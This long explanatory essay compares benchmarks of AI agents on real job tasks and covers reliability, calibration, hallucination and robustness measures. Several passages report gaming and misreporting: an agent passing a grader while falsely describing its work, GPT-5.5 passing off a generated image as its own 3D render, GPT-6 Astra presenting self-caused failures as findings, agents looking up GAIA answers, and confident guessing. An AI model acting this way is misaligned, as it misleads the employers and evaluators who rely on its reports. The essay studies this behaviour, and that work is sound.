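An employer who commissions a market report rarely has a program that can check it, so somebody reads it and decides whether to use it or send it back. Several research groups have built tests around that kind of decision, using tasks from real jobs. Their results differ widely, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring 71% on one test and 2.5% on another.

### How job-based tests differ

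The designers of such a test have to decide where the tasks come from, how much background material the agent receives and who judges the result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and APEX-Agents on these points. AutomationBench, which Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes, works differently from all of them. (Zapier sells software that links office applications.)

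| Test | Source of tasks | Background supplied | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Only what the task needs | Experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's |
| RLI | Freelancers had already done them for clients | Only what the task needs | People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | Many irrelevant files as well | A language model applies a rubric |
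| AutomationBench | Zapier modelled them on its customers' work | A simulated company's records and messages | A program checks the records afterwards |

The advantage of using real projects is that somebody paid for them. But the RLI needed work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards design, video and music. Experts who write tasks from scratch can cover more occupations, though their tasks may be tidier than the ones they do at work. APEX-Agents also used language models to make its tasks harder, and it is unclear how unrepresentative this made them.

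Background material can make a task much harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks belong to projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts to search. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks. That is a strict standard, because an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all of them only 12% of the time.

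The choice of judge determines which faults count. An expert comparing two reports may favour the more polished one, even if it contains an error that would matter more to a client. AutomationBench avoids matters of taste by grading with a program, but the program doesn't check the agent's reply. An agent could therefore update the records correctly, give its user a false account of what it did, and still pass.

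### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and professionals needed about seven hours for a typical one. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quotation as a spreadsheet. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

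The latest top score that Brand and Burnham give is 74%, from February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro earned it by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time and split the rest evenly, each would score 57%, so the model's score should be compared with 57% rather than 100%.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI from 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost about $630. A few large projects raise those averages, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold.

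Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

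*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the November figure, along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little specialist software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which was more expensive to use. These changes cannot explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.8 had the same time and tools in July and scored only 8.3%.

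The automation rate of 41.3% is not the share of jobs that AI could do, because the RLI leaves out physical work, anything that requires talking to the client, and projects whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score well on tests like these to change how people work rather than replace them, with workers spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

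### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) at a medium setting. The difference in settings probably explains little of the gap. The amount of background information can't explain it either, because both tests supply only what the task needs. Both also have people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

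The length of the projects does not seem to be the explanation, although RLI projects take people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that, within the RLI, models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished within minutes some that take people a long time, such as digital art. The Center therefore rejected METR's time-horizon method for this kind of work.

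The type of output probably matters most. GDPval mainly requires research and writing, delivered as documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce directly. Many RLI projects require a 3D model or an animation, so the agent has to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. When Scale Labs examined early failures, it found poor quality in 45.6% of them, including work it called "child-like", and missing or unfinished files in 35.7%. Software also held agents back, because they had to use less capable alternatives to programs such as Photoshop, which does not run on the test's Linux computers. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the designers improved the tools and extended the time limit.

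Judging such work requires the same skills as doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had accepted only 6.25%. In one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking progress.

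### GPT-6 Astra's workplace scores

OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on three other tests of workplace skills, alongside the scores of earlier models.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
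| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. The score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra's 72.6% isn't the share of tasks it completed. An agent could score 75% by doing three-quarters of every task and finishing none. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more in speed than in score, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

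AutomationBench has more than 600 unpublished tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. For each task, the agent gets a request and works in a simulated company whose customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets are held in up to 47 imitation applications. Astra's score was the highest so far, but the size of its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain because sources disagree about Sol's score. OpenAI reports 18.1% for Sol, while Wade Foster of Zapier reports 28.8% in a post that eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* reprints. Astra's score is 2.3 times the lower figure and 1.4 times the higher one. Scores also vary by department. On Zapier's later leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources with 43%, while the second-placed model in another department scores 60%.

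Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks supplied by experts in 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. The College Fix, an American news site about universities, reported that models scored below 25% on it and that every agent, including Claude Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. Yet Fable 5 has an overall score of 48.7% in OpenAI's table, presumably because the two figures come from different task selections or scoring rules. Astra's 59.3% is therefore comparable only with the other scores in OpenAI's table. That overall score also doesn't show whether Astra can do any of the hardest tasks.

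### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, where it already knows what it would accept from an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

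*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. An employer comparing the two only on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, would have missed this difference because they roughly tie on it.

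In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may not catch their own mistakes. They did better at analysing a data centre, which was a more clearly defined job. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor there, though not the level it expects of an employee.

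*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

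A model that scores 65% may have met the easier criteria, so the score doesn't show how close it is to replacing an employee. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Somebody also has to find the mistakes, and if that means redoing the analysis, a draft that is two-thirds right may save little time.

But "none on any task" sounds worse than it is. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. If a test drops each task that models master, the models will keep failing the rest. The models also didn't get comments on a draft and a chance to revise it, as human employees usually do.

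Testing different kinds of work can reverse the ranking. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect powerful AI to be worth the most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They think GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy or an official classification. Their approach is reasonable for predicting who will pay for the most expensive models, but it is less informative about ordinary work because they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate.

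### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has a much larger supply of real tasks, because its researchers hand work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which means watching a model for signs of trouble while it learns, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure is surprising if models are best at work that a program can check, since programs can test code. The tests may cover only part of the job. Code that serves millions of people also has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so an agent could pass every test and still write code that a researcher can't use.

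OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some used up to $23,000. This is only weak evidence that the work is worth that much, because OpenAI does not charge its own staff list prices.

### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work?

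In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares these internal results with the forecasts that people draw from METR's time horizons. He concludes that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one seen inside Google. For Google, he relies on the company's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

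The longer horizons in this comparison are estimates of what METR would have measured, based on models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam links this kind of extrapolation to a post on X by the account ben_j_todd. The ratios depend a good deal on which models are used. The ratios of 33 and 41 use estimates matched to the companies' own models. Using the leading models on 1 September, which have an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, raises the ratios to 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by these higher ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

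Even without extrapolation, a large gap remains. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. The latest horizon from METR's own tests was about a working week, roughly 20 times as long.

But METR and OpenAI do not count success in the same way. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas OpenAI's came up during somebody's research, and the agent had to finish them unaided. An agent that stopped to ask where a file was would presumably fail, even if it then did everything well. The human times may also differ. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, rather than a newcomer like METR's contractors, the internal horizon would be shorter even if the agent performed identically.

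Some real requests are also impossible for any agent, perhaps because the data do not exist or the idea does not work. Naam lists these among the objections to the comparison. They could matter a great deal at 80% success, as the earlier example of an agent with a 12-hour horizon shows. Suppose that a certain share of tasks of every length is impossible and the agent's ability on the rest stays the same.

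| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 minutes | 12 hours |
| 10% | 22 minutes | 8 hours |
| 15% | 7 minutes | 7 hours |
| 20% | None | 5 hours |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks to a tenth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Impossible tasks could so explain much of Naam's ratio of 33, but not the twentyfold gap at 50%. That gap is better evidence for Naam's main point, that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. METR agrees, and Naam credits it with trying to improve its tests, including in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

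METR's chart may still be accurate for the tasks METR tested, but a horizon of a week on those tasks does not mean that an AI system can be trusted with any week-long job.

Naam also argues that progress at work is much slower than forecast, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far less than predicted between June and October. But the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which suggests faster progress. That rise nearly triples the odds of success. If success falls with task length as gradually as it does for the agent in the example, the rise is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's latest trend.

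Both calculations assume that researchers kept handing over the same kinds of task, but they probably didn't. People tend to give an assistant harder work once it has done easier work well, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would make it look faster. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give each new model the same sample of old requests, including the ones that earlier agents failed.

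## Does it succeed every time, and does it know when it will fail?

An employer can't learn from an average success rate whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones. A manager can give currency conversions to somebody else if the agent always gets them wrong. But if it gets one in five wrong with no pattern, somebody has to check them all, unless the agent can say which ones it is unsure about.

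### The chance of succeeding every time

An airline's refund agent has to apply the same policy to every customer, so one correct decision in several tries is not good enough. For work like this, Yao and colleagues' customer-service test τ-bench (2024) used a measure called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed:

pass^k = average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

Here *p* is the agent's probability of succeeding at a given task on one attempt. If *p* is 80% on every task, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the agent instead always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, pass^8 is 80%.

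Real agents fall in between. METR found in 2025 that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The third row of this table assumes it succeeded half the time on that last group.

| Pattern of success | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
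| Always succeeds at 80% of tasks, never at the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's results are much closer to always succeeding or always failing on a given task than to succeeding half the time on every task. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. GPT-5 would therefore probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it solved in all six runs.

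A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the agent in the first row, pass@8 is almost 100%, so a company could accurately describe the same agent as scoring 17%, 80% or nearly 100%. The highest figure applies when a program can pick out the correct attempt, as with code that has to pass tests, and the lowest applies when each attempt takes effect immediately.

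### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Pass^k measures only repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues looked for a fuller account of reliability in industries where failures can kill people. A nuclear reactor's protection system must respond the same way every time conditions require a shutdown. Carmakers test how vehicles behave when a sensor breaks. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely each is, while aviation regulators require the worst failures to be the rarest.

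The researchers found the same four concerns across these industries and turned them into 12 measures for AI agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
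| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and effort stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Instructions | Accuracy when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
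| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

As described earlier, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)² and robustness is a ratio of two accuracies. Resource consistency is e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average coefficient of variation (each resource's standard deviation divided by its mean). An agent scores about 0.90 if its resource use typically varies by a tenth of the mean, and 0.37 if it varies by as much as the mean.

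The overall score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Consistency is the average of three parts: outcomes, actions and resources. The two measures of action together count as one part. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score, which a later example explains.

As mentioned earlier, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of this average because averages hide rare disasters. They calculate a separate safety score as:

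safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. But this score is also an average, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits serious violations on 1% of them. A buyer needs the separate measures of compliance and harm to tell these agents apart.

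### Fifteen models on two tests

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15. All are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

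Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to check the transcripts for broken rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, gives the results. These are six of the 15 agents, in order of accuracy:

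| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 66.5% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

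Those two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest on the dashboard. The dashboard does not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models, so the finding covers only models released up to about mid-2026.

The consistency figures have also changed since the first version. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the original results, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Four readers then noticed that the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, even one where the agent had succeeded four times out of five. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36, and the range on the dashboard is now 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to look up the GAIA answers.

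### How far behind is reliability?

The size of the gap depends partly on how it is measured. The most reliable agent scores 58 percentage points higher than the least reliable one on accuracy, but only 0.18 higher on reliability, or 18 points on the same scale. However, the least reliable agent already scores much higher on reliability than on accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower, so reliability looks much less far behind on this measure. This compares agents rather than progress over time, so it does not refute the finding.

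Equal weighting also narrows the range of overall scores. Every agent scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so a third of the overall score barely distinguishes between them. Averaging only consistency and predictability would give scores from a little under 0.6 to 0.83, a wider range than the overall scores' 0.69 to 0.87. The choice of weights also affects the ranking. The agent with the highest robustness score succeeds at only about half of its tasks, and a different agent leads on each of the other two dimensions.

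Rabanser and colleagues accept that users should choose weights to suit their purpose. A brainstorming tool, for instance, would be poor if it produced the same ideas every time. Variation in the order of an agent's actions may also be harmless in many jobs, although it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation, since 26 airline requests and 165 research questions are a small part of what people ask agents to do. The researchers also used only one harness for each test. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to software engineering, data transformation and function calling, in which a model calls other programs. It found that agents that coped with reworded instructions were systematically brittle when the structure of the task changed. In one experiment, the agent had to retrieve the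 description of a software problem from a simulated issue tracker instead of receiving it directly.

Rabanser and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their agents mostly handled changes to the environment well and had more trouble with rewording. But the changes were not equally demanding, because finding a problem description in another system requires extra steps and reading a date in a new format does not. High environment scores on the Princeton dashboard are therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope when an employer replaces its software.

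Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong about the future, since agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

Accuracy could also become so high that the pattern of failures no longer matters. For agents that work unsupervised in high-stakes settings, the three researchers think this would require accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handled 1,000 refunds a day would then make between one mistake a day and one every 100 days. Much lower reliability may be enough where a person reviews the work before it takes effect, which helps explain why coding assistants spread despite their errors.

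### Confidence that carries information

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration score is 1 minus that average.

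Calibration alone doesn't show whether an agent can predict which tasks it will fail. Three hypothetical agents, Fir, Hazel and Rowan, each attempt the same ten tasks, succeeding at seven and failing at three. Fir reports 70% confidence on every task, which matches its success rate but doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Rowan reports 95% on every task. Hazel reports 90% on its seven successes and 20% on its three failures.

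| Agent | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Hazel | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rowan | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Fir is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which three tasks went wrong, so someone has to check all ten. With Hazel, they could check only the three tasks with low confidence. Discrimination measures this difference by taking every pair of one success and one failure and calculating the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

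The Brier score takes both properties into account:

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each of Fir's successes adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to its total error, and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Fir's average error is 0.21, so its score is 0.79. Rowan scores lower because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Forecasters usually publish the error itself, so lower is better in their figures.

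Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Anthropic's, were much better calibrated than earlier ones, but not consistently better at identifying their own failures (discrimination). On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, tied for the lowest of the 15. On τ-bench, the agents were overconfident, and most models' stated confidence did not indicate whether a particular task had gone well.

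A model may become better calibrated by learning roughly how often it succeeds, without learning which tasks it is likely to fail. Some of the gain in predictability may come from higher accuracy alone. If an agent reports 95% confidence on every task, its Brier score (where higher is better) rises from 0.28 to 0.82 when its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in reliability between the least and most reliable agents, so the modest improvement in the overall reliability score may partly reflect higher accuracy.

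The researchers also asked for an agent's confidence only after it had finished, so their test shows whether an agent can detect that it has failed. A manager deciding which tasks to hand over would want a forecast beforehand. An agent might be better or worse at forecasting, since it would not yet have the results of its work to go on.

How confident an agent should be before it acts depends on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs *m* times as much as a success is worth, acting makes sense only when the probability of success is above:

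*m* ÷ (*m* + 1)

If a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good, an agent should act only when its chance of success is above 80%, and that threshold rises to 99% if the mistake does 99 times as much harm. An overconfident agent will act too often in either case.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot had given no sign of uncertainty and had no way to pass the question to someone who knew the policy.

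### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Chatbots face a simpler version of the same choice whenever they do not know a fact, because they can either say so or guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions without multiple-choice options. It calls the result the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

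The denominator includes questions the model declined to answer and excludes those it answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The OpenAI figures are for both models at maximum effort and come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini rates come from *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

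These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many questions each model got right. One model might answer 60% of the questions correctly, get 20% wrong and decline 20%. Another might answer 20% correctly, get 20% wrong and decline 60%. Both give the same number of wrong answers, but the first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second a rate of 25%. Yet the first is right three times out of four when it answers, compared with half the time for the second.

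A model can get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon probably did not get its low rate this way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon led the AA-Omniscience part of the company's Intelligence Index in October, and that part gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding guesses.

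Newer models do not always guess less often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, which suggests that some of that improvement was lost, although the two figures may come from different versions of the test. The rate also rose between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Carbon scored higher on the overall index.

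A student revising for an exam may still be better off with a model that answers more questions correctly but also guesses more, provided the student checks important answers. A pharmacist who needs to know a safe dose might prefer one that more often declines to answer. Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, so its published rate cannot show whether a model that declines a question today would guess at it tomorrow.

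## Does it still work when conditions change or someone attacks it?

When a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images may differ slightly from the ones its diagnostic software learned from. Researchers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. An attacker, by contrast, tries to make a system fail deliberately, as when a forger keeps altering a cheque until a bank's software accepts it. People use "robust" for systems that withstand either shifts or attacks, but software that works well with new scanners may still be easy to fool on purpose.

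### Average error and worst-case error

Two formulas separate these meanings:

average error = E[L(f(x), y)]

worst-case error = E[max over allowed changes δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph, *y* is the correct answer, and *f*(*x*) is the system's answer. The loss, L, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E means the average over all inputs. δ is a change an opponent may make to the input, and "max" selects the change that causes the highest loss. After a distribution shift, the formula for average error stays the same, but the inputs come from a different source.

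Suppose a test contains 100 photographs, each in ten versions with slightly different lighting. A program called Linden makes 20 errors, each on a different photograph. Its average error is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. But an opponent who can choose the lighting can make it fail on 20 of the 100 photographs, so its worst-case error is 20%. Another program, Maple, fails on every version of five photographs and on nothing else, so its error is 5% on both measures. Linden is better for an ordinary user, although Maple is harder to attack.

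A system can also improve on one measure but not the other. Suppose an earlier Linden got two versions of each of those 20 photographs wrong. Correcting one version of each would have cut its average error from 4% to 2%, but its worst-case error would have stayed at 20%.

### A second ImageNet

For about a decade, researchers measured progress in image recognition with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt its test set as faithfully as they could. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

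The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. If the drop had come from researchers spending years tuning their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest of the new photographs, so they attributed the drop to small differences in how people had selected the images. By one measure, those differences lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it, though people do about equally well on both sets.

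The old and new scores of the models lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such trends to separate robustness from general skill. They defined effective robustness as:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

A model's accuracy is acc₁ on the ordinary test and acc₂ after the shift. The function β gives the post-shift accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, but the straight line is close enough to work through their example of two hypothetical models.

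| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| New accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Expected new accuracy | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

Model B is still slightly better on the new photographs, so it would be the sensible choice for labeling them. But Model A keeps more of its skill than you would expect from its original score, so whatever its developers did might be worth copying.

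Rabanser and colleagues do not make this adjustment in the ratio they use for agents. On this line, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy would have a ratio of 0.86 and one with 90% accuracy a ratio of 0.89, although neither is unusually robust. Part of an apparent gain in robustness may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques for making models more robust did not help with natural shifts, and a model's resistance to artificial damage, such as blur or simulated fog, at best weakly predicted its performance on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the best of these models gained only about two points of effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet and similar sets, and some gained none.

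Models trained to resist deliberate pixel changes had mixed results on neighbouring video frames, where tiny differences can change a model's answer. On one of the two test sets, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than expected. But because they started with lower accuracy, such models of one common design still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames of that set than the ordinary version did.

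### School mathematics with the details changed

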